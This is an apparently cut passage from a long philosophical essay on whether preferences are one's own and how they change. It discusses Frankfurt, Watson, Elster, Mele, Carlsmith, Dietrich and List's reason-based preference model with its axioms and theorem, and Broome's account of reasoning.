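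- smoking ≻ abstaining
- preferring abstaining ≻ preferring smoking

They do not contradict each other, because they rank different things, and the second is a higher-order preference.

It is less clear how the smoker could come to have both preferences, since Jeffrey's notation records the conflict without explaining it. If he cares about a preference only for what it would lead him to do, he should be glad to prefer smoking, because he knows that preferring abstaining would lead him to abstain, which he now thinks is worse. For him to wish he preferred abstaining, either he must also care about something else, such as what sort of man he is, or "smoking ≻ abstaining" must describe only a passing urge and not his overall view.

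The notation also does not distinguish cases that Frankfurt separates. In the previous section, an uncle offered the student $10,000 to prefer medicine, whatever she went on to study. She would then prefer preferring medicine, but like the doctor she need not want this preference to move her to act. If the uncle paid her only for acting on the preference, she might have a second-order volition as well. It seems odd that his money could help make the preference hers, but Frankfurt cannot easily rule this out because he puts no limit on what such volitions can be based on.

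Amartya Sen, in papers from the same decade, ranked whole orderings and not single preferences. He was attacking the habit, common among economists, of giving each person one ranking that is supposed to describe his interests, his welfare and his choices all at once. Sen thought a person could have different rankings for these, and could rank the rankings themselves, for example by how moral they are. Take an invented diner who thinks he ought to eat less meat:

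| Ordering | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one he has | Beef | Fish | Lentils |
| A modest reform | Fish | Beef | Lentils |
| The one he thinks right | Lentils | Fish | Beef |

A person might rank possible orderings of foods, placing the one that favors lentils highest and the one that favors beef lowest. He may know that he will never love lentils, but he can still count coming to prefer fish to beef as progress. This is useful because people who try to change what they want usually get only part of the way. But the ordering someone ranks highest may be a saint's and may feel quite foreign to him, so admiring a set of preferences does not make them his own.

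### Watson's objection and Frankfurt's answers

In *Free Agency*, Gary Watson (1975) asked why a second-order desire should have any special authority, since adding another desire to a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". An unwilling addict, for example, might want his desire to refrain to win but also have some wish to be ruled by his craving. He would then have two conflicting second-order desires, and he might be as indifferent to which one wins as the wanton is to a conflict between first-order desires. If a third-order desire is needed to determine which side is really his, the same question arises about that desire.

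Frankfurt had foreseen the regress. He said in 1971 that when someone commits himself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so that no further question remains. Watson replied that this just forbids the question, and that if commitment is what makes a desire someone's own, higher-order desires don't explain it.

Watson distinguishes desiring from valuing. A person can desire something without valuing it, as when a mother has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, or a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. Neither sees any good in the act, not even a small amount that other considerations outweigh. For Watson, a person's values are the ends and principles she would defend, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as making for a good life. They express her own point of view in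 a way that an urge does not, because she cannot step back from all of them at once and can reject some only from the standpoint of others.

He also thinks that Frankfurt gets the order wrong. People deciding what to do usually ask which course is most worth taking, not which of their desires they would like to be moved by. Once they have answered, they naturally want to be moved by the desire that matches. This describes the student better, since she spent the spring thinking about hospitals and laboratories and little about her own desires.

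Watson recognizes that an attitude can sound like a value without being one. A man raised to believe that divorce is wicked may still shrink from it when he sees no reason to stay married. Pomona College course notes on Frankfurt raise the question of whether someone might be more free in acting on a first-order desire than on a second-order one. A woman raised to be ashamed of her ambition might be such a case. She wants her ambition not to move her, so Frankfurt would say the ambition is not her own. Watson could say this of the shame instead, provided that she would not defend it on calm reflection. But if her upbringing was thorough enough, she would defend it, and Watson would have to agree with Frankfurt. Watson later conceded that people sometimes throw themselves into things they do not think best, which is another difficulty for his view.

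Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, follows Frankfurt's two further attempts to stop the regress. In the 1980s Frankfurt compared committing oneself to a desire with checking a sum. Someone who adds up a column of figures could go on checking for ever, but stopping is not arbitrary if his results agree and he has no reason to expect a different one. Similarly, a person who finds no conflict or doubt about a desire can decide in its favour, and the decision makes it fully his.

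The comparison with checking arithmetic helps less than it seems to. Rechecking a sum is useful because the sum has a correct total, and agreement among the results is evidence that one has found it. Unless there is likewise something for a desire to get right, an agent's lack of doubt about it is not evidence of anything further. If there is such a thing, it seems to be what Watson calls value, which would explain what makes a desire the agent's own without any hierarchy of desires.

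In 1992 Frankfurt dropped the idea that identifying with a desire takes a further act. On his new view, a person identifies with a desire if he is satisfied with it, meaning he has no tendency to change his condition. Satisfaction is not another attitude, so he need not be satisfied with it in turn. But David Velleman pointed out that a depressed person may also have no tendency to change anything. Peeters adds that a satisfied person starts to look like a wanton. Frankfurt did require the lack of restlessness to come from reflection on one's own state, but Peeters finds it hard to see how a mere absence could come from reflection.

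Velleman also raised a more troubling objection, using the case of one of Freud's patients, who both loved and hated his father and dealt with this by acknowledging only the love. Velleman thinks that disowning the hatred made the patient ill, and that Frankfurt is in effect recommending the same thing. Frankfurt (2005) agrees that dividing oneself into a part that wants and a part that supervises damages spontaneity and can lead to psychological disorders.

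The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, rereading twenty-five years of Frankfurt's articles, noticed that Frankfurt first asked what makes a desire someone's own, so that others may hold him responsible for acting on it, and later became more concerned with wholeheartedness as a way to live. Wholeheartedness is more plausible as an ideal than as a test of ownership. The student was torn in April, and so not wholehearted, but it would be strange to tell her that neither preference was hers.

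### Sour grapes

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is about people who stop wanting what they cannot have, like the fox in the fable who concludes that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Suppose the medical school rejects the student, and within two weeks she comes to believe that she never much cared for medicine. Her desire went away because it was painful, not because she decided to give it up. Her new indifference is an adaptive preference, and it may pass Frankfurt's tests very well, because she has no conflict and no wish to change.

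Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which people deliberately shape their own wants, as Stoics and Buddhists have recommended. The vegetarian in the previous section who taught herself to enjoy meat and the man who learned to love running were both doing this. The planner knows what she is doing and why. She also tends to find more to like in what she has, whereas the fox thinks less of what he has lost.

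One way to tell an adaptive preference from one based on experience is to bring the lost option back. Suppose the medical school writes again to offer the student a place. If her old enthusiasm returns immediately, the rejection had been suppressing it. If she has meanwhile found out what she likes about physics, the offer should not make much difference. Elster makes the related point about freedom that if someone could have a thing and still does not want it, she cannot be indifferent simply because it is out of reach.

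Elster was worried about utilitarians and others who judge a society by how far people get what they want. If poor people have learned to want little, a government could do well by that standard without helping them. Sen made much the same complaint about measuring the welfare of very deprived people by how content they say they are.

Other philosophers think adaptation is judged too harshly. A man of fifty who gave up hope of becoming a concert pianist and no longer minds does not seem to have made a mistake. Nobody could live with every want that circumstances had frustrated. Elizabeth Barnes has argued that when disabled people say they prefer their own lives, it is too hasty to discount this on the ground that they must have adapted. People who discount it have usually already assumed that those lives are worse, which is the point in dispute. Some defenders propose that an adaptive preference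 is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection, even if she never does reflect.

This test is rather easy to pass. Whatever made the fox stop wanting the grapes could also make him approve of having stopped. The choice-blindness experiments, in which people defend choices they never made, also give reason to be careful about relying on endorsement after the fact.

Adaptation is evidence that someone did not reason her way to a preference. The relief of no longer wanting medicine is a benefit of the attitude, not evidence about medicine. The planner also responds to such benefits, but openly, by taking steps to change the preference. An adapted preference is not necessarily a bad one, and she could still find good reasons for it later and make it her own. How a preference began may therefore matter less than what has happened to it since.

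### Manipulation and history

The hardest cases for Frankfurt and Watson are those in which nothing is wrong with the person's present state of mind. In a 1995 book on autonomy, Alfred Mele imagined two equally gifted philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works very hard because, after much thought, she values philosophy above nearly everything else. Beth likes other things as well and works shorter hours. Their dean, who wants more publications, studies what motivates Ann and hires brainwashers, who secretly give Beth the same values while she sleeps and erase her competing ones. Beth wakes up surprised, thinks it over, and fully endorses her new values.

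Beth's desires are now structured like Ann's. She has the second-order volitions, would defend her values when calm, and is as satisfied as anyone could be. A theorist who looks only at present structure must conclude that Beth's devotion to philosophy is as much her own as Ann's is. Mele thinks this is plainly false, and most readers of the case agree. Requiring desires of a still higher order does not help, since a manipulator could implant those too.

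Frankfurt accepted this result. In a 1971 footnote, he supposes that someone else deliberately got the willing addict addicted. He says both may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, just as two people who flick two switches at the same moment may each be fully responsible for turning on a light. He later said much the same about someone who receives a whole new character from a manipulator. This sounds less outrageous given that nobody chose the causes that formed them. The Pomona College notes raise the question of whether it matters how a person's desires came to agree with one another, and mention upbringing. Anyone who thinks the dean's manipulation keeps Beth's values from being her own has to explain why Ann's upbringing by her parents doesn't do the same to Ann's.

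Mele's explanation is that the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to assess and control her own values, which she would otherwise have used, and left her with values she cannot now get rid of. A small child has hardly any such ability to bypass, and an older one can gradually revise what her parents taught her. Mele's condition for owning a value is therefore negative, since it rules out a history like Beth's but does not require any particular history.

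John Christman based the condition on the person's own view of the process. In a 1991 paper, he argued that a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended. Her lack of resistance must not come from something that prevents her from reflecting, and she must not be deceiving herself. In later work, he asked instead whether she would feel alienated from the desire when she thought about how she came to have it. If the student learned that her teacher had marked her generously to draw her into physics, she might feel cheated or amused. For Christman, whether her mother's complaint is justified depends largely on which reaction she would have.

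Whether Beth endorses her new values depends on when one asks her. The old Beth, who went home at six, would have fought the brainwashers, while the new Beth is grateful to them because she loves philosophy and regrets her wasted evenings. If the old Beth decides whether the new values are her own, it is hard to see how anyone could come to own a value that her earlier self would have opposed, and many good changes involve such values. If the new Beth decides, the dean can make the values hers simply by having her brainwashed thoroughly enough. By hypothesis she now reflects as well as Ann does, which counts against the objection that the brainwashing impaired her reflection.

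Accounts that make ownership depend on an agent's history also face problem cases. In a later book, Mele imagines a goddess, Diana, who knows all the laws of a deterministic world and creates a fertilised egg so that the resulting man, Ernie, will do a certain thing thirty years later. Ernie grows up normally, without interference or bypassing. Readers who think that Beth's values are not her own often feel the same about Ernie's, although nothing in his history violates Mele's condition. And if lightning produced an exact copy of Ann with no past, at least some of the values the copy held might still be the copy's own.

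Part of the reaction to Beth may be a reaction to the dean, who wronged her. To test this, suppose that a harmless lump in Beth's brain had the same effect overnight. Some people will be just as sure that the new values are not hers, and for them the case counts against looking only at present structure. Others will be less sure, and should wonder how much of their confidence came from disapproving of the brainwashers.

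Real influence is usually less clear than this. In a single afternoon, the same teacher may engage a student's judgement by making physics vivid and bypass it by exploiting her loneliness. Williams saw no sharp line between reasoning and conversion, so a historical theorist will find it difficult to draw one between these two kinds of influence.

### Carlsmith on idealised values

Another way to settle whether a preference is really the student's is to ask what she would want if she knew more and thought better. On this view, she can answer her mother by saying that an improved version of herself would still choose physics. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines a general form of this idea, on which something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would favour it after some process of improvement. The "because" means that the improved self's attitudes make the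 thing valuable for her, rather than detecting a value it already had. Followers of Hume can find this attractive because it lets people be wrong about what to value even if nothing in the world determines what they should value.

Some mistakes are easy to handle in this way. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but he is wrong about a fact, because the puppy is a robot that feels nothing. If he knew this, he would stop caring about it in the same way. Carlsmith thinks such cases make the view look better than it is. Betty's case is harder. She is passionate about a cause but would reject her own feelings if she knew they came from wanting to impress a friend. Here the process has to discard one attitude in favour of another, which requires some way of choosing between them.

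Carlsmith assumes that people have a tangle of wants, habits and intuitions, rather than a distinct set of goals that could be held fixed while their knowledge increased. The improvement process is supposed to turn this tangle into values. So nobody can test a process by asking whether it preserved a person's values, because her values just are whatever the process produces.

Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists. You consider yourself an altruist, but you learn that it would convert you too. The novel contains no falsehoods or bad logic. It may be a kind of brainwashing, or it may show its readers a more compelling way to live, and after reading it you would certainly say the latter. Whether your idealised values include egoism depends on whether the ideal process includes reading this novel.

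Persuasion is arguably suspect if it would have worked whatever the message was, as with an orator who can convince anyone of anything. The novel passes this test because its effect depends on what is in it. Love of one's family or home town would partly fail, since most people would have become attached to a different family or town if they had grown up there.

Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing the process.

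1. **Choose it without consulting the person's attitudes.** Full information is the most promising standard. But a being who knew everything would need a mind so large that its wishes might mean nothing to us. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world is full of tiny flowing mirrors and who cannot explain what is good about them. People who learn the same facts in a different order may also end up with different values. And if Hume is right that the facts we have cannot tell us what to want for its own sake, having all of them will not help.
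2. **Use the person's actual attitudes about how to improve.** She may be torn about these as well. Carlsmith compares this to a group that cannot agree on a voting procedure and gets the advice to vote on it using the best one. It is also unclear why her attitudes about procedures should overrule her other attitudes, which is Watson's complaint about second-order desires in a new place. And she could be wrong about procedures, for example by favouring one that fixed her beliefs before she had learned anything.
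3. **Use the attitudes she would have if idealised.** This is circular, because one has to know already what idealising her involves. It is no help to require that the process approve of itself. Someone who brainwashed you into caring only about paperclips could easily get you to regard the brainwashing as enlightenment.

One could add checks, such as having ten copies of you think for a thousand years while ten more approve each step. But there is no clear reason to stop there rather than use a hundred copies, a million years, or another layer of supervisors. This is the same regress that Frankfurt's account faces, with layers of supervisors instead of levels of desire.

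Carlsmith concludes that people must partly create themselves, rather than just discover and follow a self that already exists. A person can still ask what various improved versions of herself would want, and treat them as advisers, but she has to decide which of them to trust and how far. This choice is a little like Chang's creation of a reason by an act of will. Carlsmith admits to having no finished account of how it differs from picking at random, except that the person who makes it is not indifferent, as she would be between two cans of soup. L. A. Paul's doubts about choosing authentically among lives one cannot yet imagine also apply here.

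### What a defender of idealisation can say

The best reply, which Carlsmith sketches with some sympathy, is that idealisation need not settle every question about the student's values. Hardly any idealised version of her would devote her life to eating bricks or torturing cats, whichever sensible process produced that version. If nearly all the versions agree on something, she would be mistaken to disagree. Where they differ, a defender can say that her values are indeterminate, just as it is indeterminate whether some men are bald even though many others clearly are.

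A defender could treat the novel similarly, by imagining that the altruist reads it and the best answers to it in many different orders. If she ends up an egoist only when the novel comes last, its effect looks like an accident of timing. If she becomes an egoist whatever the order, she should at least be less confident about her altruism.

Somebody still has to decide which processes count as sensible, and Carlsmith can raise the same question about that decision. The objection is weaker here, because brick-eating is ruled out wherever exactly the boundary is drawn. The drawback is that the student's improved selves may disagree about the very thing she wants advice on. Some well-informed and thoughtful versions of her would probably be doctors and others physicists, and both Carlsmith and his opponent would then tell her to choose.

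They disagree about what follows when the improved selves do agree. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed to think that his own idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could refuse to follow that self. Even if every process of idealisation turned him into a Voldemort, that would be one more fact about him, and he could decide what to do about it. A defender of idealisation should ask which values the friend relies on when he refuses. As Watson said, people can reject some of their values only by relying on other values, so the friend must be relying on the ones he has now. If those may always overrule what he would think with more knowledge and thought, it is hard to see how he could ever be wrong about what to value, except by getting his facts wrong as Alfred did.

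## A formal model in which preferences are worked out from the reasons that move the agent

If people can reject some of their values only by relying on other values, then something in them has to stay the same while the rest changes. Dietrich and List built a formal theory with this structure. In their theory, the considerations that move a person can change over time, but how she weighs them against one another stays fixed. Her preferences at any time follow from the considerations that move her then and how she weighs them.

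### The parts of the model

The model has four parts.

- **Options.** These are the things the agent ranks, such as courses, cars or whole possible worlds. She can have only one of them.
- **Properties.** Each option either has or lacks each property. A course may or may not include a lot of mathematics, for example.
- **The motivating set, M.** This contains the properties that currently move the agent. She may know perfectly well about other properties, but they make no difference to her ranking.
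- **The weighing relation, ≥.** This ranks combinations of properties against one another.

To compare two options, one ignores every property outside M and looks at what is left. Write M(x) for the properties in M that option x has. Then:

x ≽ y in state M if and only if M(x) ≥ M(y)

In words, the agent weakly prefers x to y when the motivating properties of x rank at least as high as those of y.

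Suppose only two properties of a course could ever move the student: that a great professor teaches it, and that it includes a lot of mathematics. Medicine has the professor, physics has the mathematics, and biology has neither. Her weighing relation is:

{professor, mathematics} > {professor} > {mathematics} > { }

| What moves her | Medicine | Physics | Biology | Her ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
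| Both properties | {professor} | {mathematics} | { } | medicine ≻ physics ≻ biology |
| The professor only | {professor} | { } | { } | medicine ≻ physics ∼ biology |
| The mathematics only | { } | {mathematics} | { } | physics ≻ medicine ∼ biology |
| Neither | { } | { } | { } | medicine ∼ physics ∼ biology |

In March both properties move her, so she ranks medicine first. By May she no longer cares who teaches her, so she ranks physics first. Her weighing relation is the same in both months. It also predicts how she would rank courses nobody has offered her yet. In March, for example, she would have ranked a mathematical course with a great professor above all three.

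The extra structure also distinguishes between people with the same ranking. Another student may put medicine first because the professor is the only reason that moves her. If the professor retires, she will be indifferent between the three courses, while someone moved by both properties will switch to physics. When two people disagree even after sharing all their information, standard theory can only combine their rankings into a compromise. Dietrich and List can also ask whether different things move them or whether they weigh the same things differently.

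AI researchers have since made a similar complaint about taking preferences as given. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences leave out much of the content of the values behind them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes "thick models of value" to separate lasting values from passing preferences.

### Two axioms and a theorem

Dietrich and List show exactly what the formula assumes by setting two conditions on the rankings an agent would have across all her possible motivational states.

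- **Axiom 1.** If M(x) = M(y), then x ∼ y in state M. The agent is indifferent between options with the same motivating properties.
- **Axiom 2.** Suppose M′ contains everything in M and some further properties, and neither x nor y has any of the further ones. Then x ≽ y in M′ if and only if x ≽ y in M. If you start to care whether a restaurant serves Bordeaux, for instance, this should not change how you rank two dinners without wine.

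The theorem also requires that if M and M′ are possible motivating sets, then so is M ∩ M′, the set of properties they share. Given this, an agent's rankings satisfy both axioms if and only if a single weighing relation generates all the rankings by the formula.

The formula implies the axioms. If two options have the same motivating properties, the formula ranks them equally. Adding motivating properties that neither option has doesn't change M(x) or M(y), so the ranking of x and y stays the same.

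The other direction takes more work. The agent might rank {professor} above {mathematics} when comparing one pair of courses and below it when comparing another, perhaps in a different state. No single weighing relation could then fit her rankings. To rule this out, suppose that x has the same motivating properties in M as x′ has in M′, and that y has the same ones in M as y′ has in M′.

1. Move from M to M ∩ M′. Every motivating property that x or y has in M is also in M′, so the properties that drop out belong to neither option. By Axiom 2, the agent's ranking of x and y does not change.
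2. Move from M′ to M ∩ M′. By the same argument, her ranking of x′ and y′ does not change.
3. In M ∩ M′, x and x′ have the same motivating properties, and so do y and y′. By Axiom 1 she is indifferent within each pair. By transitivity, she therefore ranks x against y just as she ranks x′ against y′.

So the agent ranks two combinations of properties the same way wherever they occur, and a theorist can infer the weighing relation from her rankings.

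Dietrich and List show with a counterexample that the assumption about shared properties is needed. In terms of courses, suppose mathematics can move the student together with the professor, together with a pleasant campus, or together with both, but never on its own. When mathematics and the professor move her, she might rank a course with only the mathematics above a course with neither. When mathematics and the campus move her, she might do the reverse. These rankings need not violate either axiom, because there is no state to connect them in which only mathematics moves her, but no weighing relation fits them both.

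### Weights, and reasons that go round in a circle

In a simple special case, each property has a numerical weight and the agent adds up the weights. If the professor has a weight of 2 and the mathematics a weight of 1, then in March medicine scores 2, physics 1 and biology 0. Philosophers often describe weighing reasons for and against something in this way.

The general model also allows the effect of a property to depend on what accompanies it. A student might enjoy mathematics when someone teaches it well and dread it otherwise:

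{professor, mathematics} > {professor} > { } > {mathematics}

For her, mathematics counts in favour of a course with a great professor and against a course without one, which cannot be represented by giving the subject and the professor separate weights.

The weighing relation can be circular even though the agent's preferences are always transitive. Dietrich and List imagine a market with three cars. The Hummer is fast and big, the Beetle is fast and environmentally friendly, and the Hybrid is big and environmentally friendly. Someone might weigh speed above size, size above environmental friendliness, and environmental friendliness above speed. In any one state, her ranking of the cars is still transitive. When only speed and size move her, for example, she ranks the Hummer first, the Beetle second and the Hybrid third.

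The circle doesn't make her preferences incoherent because no car has exactly one of the three properties, so she never has to rank the three single properties against each other. If the market also included a car that was only fast, one that was only big and one that was only environmentally friendly, someone moved by all three properties would have to put these cars in order, and the circle would disappear. Dietrich and List's second theorem shows more generally that the weighing relation can be complete and transitive too if, for every combination of properties that can occur together, there is an option with exactly those properties. Coherent preferences are therefore weaker evidence of coherent reasons than one might expect, since an agent may never have met the options that would expose the circle.

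### Being moved by a property and learning a fact

The student's preferences can change between March and May without new information, though an economist could object that the student must have learned something. Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, describe people whose priorities change although learning does not seem to explain it. A businessman survives a plane crash and decides to devote his life to charity. A wine drinker who has always had some idea that wines differ in acidity and oak begins to care about them. Someone who grows rich stops caring about what matters to the poor, while remembering all the facts about poverty. People usually accumulate information, but the properties they care about can stop mattering to them, just as new ones can start to matter. The student can likewise stop caring about the professor without forgetting who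 teaches the course.

One could still redescribe all these changes as learning. "Medicine" would then be a gamble over much more detailed outcomes, and the student's preferences over those outcomes would never change. Dietrich and List think this works for some cases, but that several drawbacks make it unsuitable as a general strategy.

- In March, the student must already have given some probability to every detailed outcome that would later matter to her. She could never come across a consideration that had not occurred to her.
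- It becomes hard to explain why people switch back and forth, because learning by Bayes's rule only ever rules possibilities out.
- A recovering alcoholic may stay out of a bar because he expects the attractions of wine to take hold of him inside and reverse his preference. If only information could change his ranking, he would have no reason to distrust the ranking he would have in the bar.
- People would need beliefs and preferences about an enormous number of outcomes. Economists would keep the simplicity of fixed preferences only by assuming a much more complicated mind.

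These drawbacks make the redescription unattractive, though not impossible. The sharpness of the contrast with learning also depends on how a property comes to move someone, which Dietrich and List leave open. One of their suggestions is that the person pays attention to the property, which would make the contrast clear. Another is that the person must understand what the property is like. A policy maker may know in the abstract that an invasion means war, but be unmoved until he hears someone describe living through one. He seems to have learned something, even if he could not state it as a new fact. The businessman in the plane may be more like the policy maker than like the wine drinker.

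### Choices that depend on the setting

The alcoholic's case suggests that where a person is can affect what moves her. In *Reason-Based Rationalization*, Dietrich and List (2013) build this into the model by letting the motivating set depend on the setting in which the agent chooses. They also allow properties that depend on both the option and the setting, or on the setting alone. A yoghurt is low-fat wherever it is, but whether it is the cheapest on the shelf depends on the other yoghurts, and cheerful background music is a property only of the shop. They later extended the working paper and published it as *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016).

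Their main example is a dinner-party fruit basket containing two small apples and one big banana. Pauline likes big fruit, but she thinks it rude to take the last fruit of its kind, so she takes an apple. If the host adds a medium-sized banana, she takes the big one, because it is no longer the last banana. William has the same weighing relation as Pauline and also takes an apple from the original basket. But if the host adds a small chocolate-covered pear to that basket, the smell makes him forget his manners, and he takes the big banana.

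Pauline and William each switch from an apple to the big banana when the host adds a fruit that neither of them takes. Someone who recorded only their choices would find both equally inconsistent. In the model, the same properties motivate Pauline throughout, including one about how a fruit relates to the rest of the basket, while the set of properties that motivates William changes. Dietrich and List suggest that following social norms is often like Pauline's case, while framing effects and temptation are often like William's.

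The extension can explain foolish choices as well as polite ones. Suppose someone comparing two cars is moved only by the properties on which the cars differ. If she weighs those properties in the circle described above, she will choose the Beetle over the Hybrid, the Hybrid over the Hummer, and the Hummer over the Beetle. A dealer who showed her two cars at a time could take her money just as the dean took the academic's, even though the model explains why she makes each exchange.

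### Schwarz on whether the properties are reasons

Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, calls the theory a "rebranded version of multi-attribute utility theory" with some added flexibility. Multi-attribute utility theory is a standard tool for helping people make decisions. An analyst might list what matters to someone choosing a flat, such as the rent and the distance from work, and evaluate each flat by its combination of these attributes. Dietrich and List's innovation is to let the relevant attributes change from one situation to another. Schwarz likes the older theory and doesn't object to a model of this kind, but he doubts that it amounts to a theory of reasons.

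It is difficult to say what makes a property part of the motivating set. Suppose you prefer coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee happens to come in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A theorist could put only the colour of the cup in your motivating set and still predict your preference correctly, even though you don't care about the colour. Defining the set as the properties that really are your reasons would avoid this problem, but the model would then assume an account of reasons and could not supply one.

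Dietrich and List can meet part of this objection. Someone could pour the coffee into the blue cups and see whether you follow the coffee or the colour. Experiments that vary the reasons people consider work in a similar way. The model can also make risky predictions when a theorist adds assumptions about motivation. If at most three properties can move a person at once, they form at most eight combinations, so anyone who ranked nine options without a tie would refute the theory together with that assumption. But this only helps if being moved by a property is a psychological fact that one can investigate separately. In their 2011 paper, Dietrich and List also allow a looser reading, on which the motivating set is whatever makes the axioms hold. On that reading, Schwarz's objection succeeds, because the set need not contain anyone's reasons.​

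Schwarz's other objection is that reasons play two roles, and that Dietrich and List model only the things a person ultimately cares about. If you carry an umbrella, your reason may be that it is raining. What you like about the outcome in which you carry it is being dry, not the rain, because it would be raining anyway. The rain is a reason because it makes the umbrella a good way to stay dry. The good news about research jobs that could have moved the student towards physics is the same sort of reason as the rain.

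Dietrich and List have a version of the theory for uncertain outcomes. When there is an option for every possible combination of properties, each combination S gets a numerical weight W(S), and the agent ranks gambles by the expected value of W(M(x)). The rain could enter this version by changing the probability of staying dry, but it would be one of the agent's beliefs rather than one of her motivating reasons. The model's account of reasons therefore leaves out much of what people mention when asked for their reasons. It still includes what they want for its own sake, which is harder to explain.

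### Whether any fundamental preference changes

Suppose the student ranks a course with a great professor and no mathematics above a course with neither, and ranks any course with mathematics below both. Then she can never come to prefer physics to medicine, because mathematics counts against physics when it moves her, and she has no reason to prefer physics when it doesn't. Yet some people who hated mathematics at school come to love it.

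A defender of the model could say that such a conversion is psychologically impossible for anyone who really weighs things this way, but that would be a bold law of psychology. An easier reply is that some further property, such as the elegance of a proof, began to move her, and that she would always have ranked elegant mathematics highly. Dietrich and List make a similar move to protect Axiom 2. They imagine a man who prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant but reverses this preference when he starts to care about wine, though neither place serves any. They answer that sophisticated food must have begun to matter to him at the same time. That is plausible for the restaurants, but if a defender may always add a property, no conversion could count as evidence against a fixed weighing relation, just as no example could refute a follower of Hume who may always add a hidden desire.

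It is also hard to see why a rational person must always weigh the same things in the same way. Dietrich and List say it is an open question whether deliberation can change the weighing relation, so their account leaves out an important possibility. If the student thinks about curiosity and security, both of which already move her, and decides that curiosity matters more, she seems to have changed how she weighs them.

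Even the changes the model allows may not be changes in fundamental preferences. If the weighing relation is a preference about combinations of properties, then the student's preference for physics is derived from that relation and from what moves her, which takes the place of a belief. Dietrich and List offer this as one reading in *Where do preferences come from?*, and in their 2013 working paper they call the weighing relation the agent's "fundamental preference relation". This is awkward because they had criticised standard theory for treating fundamental preferences as fixed.

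They could avoid the problem by reading the weighing relation as a disposition. The student is disposed to prefer physics when only mathematics moves her, and this disposition is not a further preference, just as a glass's fragility is not a further breakage. Her preference for physics could then be fundamental, and it would really have changed. But on this reading the weighing relation mostly summarises how her preferences vary with what moves her, so she can no longer use it to justify them.

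### Whether the model describes reasoning

The formula connects the student's motivating set with her ranking at a given time. It does not describe how that set changed between March and May. Dietrich and List think she could have changed it by deliberating, since asking herself which properties are genuine normative reasons could influence which of them move her. But the smell of chocolate also changed William's motivating set, and the formula applies to him in the same way. The agent also does not have to compare combinations consciously. Dietrich and List say that she need not have direct access to her weighing relation and will usually be unaware of the rankings she would have in other states.

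They also give the model a normative version, which replaces M with N, the set of properties that really count, and uses a weighing relation that meets whatever standards there are for weighing them. The formula then gives the ranking the agent ought to have. Her actual preferences are justified if her own reasons and weights meet this thick standard. They are merely justifiable if some permissible set of reasons and weights would have produced the same ranking, whatever moved her. People exploit this difference when they defend a choice by citing good reasons that played no part in it.

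This version can identify a student who reaches the right ranking for the wrong reasons, but not one who comes to have the right reasons by luck. Suppose two students both stop caring about the professor and go on caring about the mathematics, one because she thought hard about what makes a course worth taking and the other because she slept badly. If they weigh things alike, they have the same motivating set and the same ranking, so the model describes them identically. Yet only the first reasoned her way to physics, and that difference must lie in the steps she took between March and May.

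## Formal models of reasoning from one attitude to another

John Broome explains how a student who reaches a new attitude by thinking hard differs from one whose attitude changes because she slept badly. The first student's existing attitudes caused her new one, but that isn't enough to make it reasoning. As McHugh and Way note in *Broome on Reasoning*, where they go on to criticise his account, not every process by which two beliefs cause a third is reasoning. The same is true of preferences. Broome's answer is that a reasoner follows a rule, so that the new attitude seems to her to follow from the old ones. She need not be able to state the rule. A child who believes that it is raining and that rain melts snow can work out that the snow will melt without having any idea what a belief is.

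The rule need not be a good one either. Someone who goes from "my horoscope recommends physics" to an intention to study physics may be reasoning, though badly. Broome therefore distinguishes whether someone reasoned from whether they reasoned correctly.

He also distinguishes reasoning from rationality, which he understands in the thin sense of coherence at one time. His main question is whether someone who knows what rationality requires can reason her way to satisfying it. He complains that many writers stop once they have listed the requirements, as if anyone who knew them could do this.

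### Putting a preference into words

Broome thinks that people reason explicitly by saying things to themselves, usually silently. This is easy with beliefs, because "it is raining" expresses the belief that it is raining. Intentions need a special word, and Broome uses "shall", as in "I shall take an umbrella". It is harder to see what the student could say to express a preference. If she says "I prefer medicine to law", she expresses a belief about herself. If she says "medicine is better than law", she expresses a belief about the two careers, which she could hold without preferring medicine.

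Broome took up this problem in *Reasoning with preferences?* (2006). He pointed out that English can express a preference with the word "rather", an idea he credited to Jonathan Dancy. The student can say to herself, "Rather medicine than law. Rather law than physics. So, rather medicine than physics."

If the student said "I prefer" each time instead of "rather", she would be reasoning about her attitudes, and her conclusion might be false, because she may not have formed the third preference yet. Dietrich and Staras point out that this kind of inference works only if the person's attitudes already follow some pattern. An observer who knows that her preferences are transitive can infer the third from the other two, but then she doesn't need reasoning to make them transitive. The pattern need not be rational. If Ann always intends the opposite of what she thinks she ought to do, and thinks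 she ought to pay her taxes, we can infer that she intends not to pay them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) surveys formal work on reasoning about preferences, but the student needs an account of how she could form a preference.

The word "rather" shows that she could express each step, but not that the steps caused anything, since she might say "so, rather medicine than physics" to announce a preference she had formed in some other way.

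### A state of mind as a set of attitudes

Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2019) formalize Broome's account in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*. They describe an agent's state of mind as the set C of all the attitudes she has at a given time. C can contain both "physics ≻ law" and "law ≻ physics", so the model can describe people whose preferences conflict.

A requirement divides the possible states of mind into those that satisfy it and those that violate it. Most requirements that philosophers and decision theorists discuss are of three types.

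| Type | What it demands | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do not have all the attitudes in F together | not F ⊆ C | Do not prefer physics to law and also law to physics |
| Completeness | Have at least one of the attitudes in U | C ∩ U ≠ ∅ | Prefer physics to law, or law to physics, or be indifferent |
| Closedness | If you have all the attitudes in P, have k as well | P ⊆ C ⇒ k ∈ C | If you prefer physics to medicine and medicine to law, prefer physics to law |

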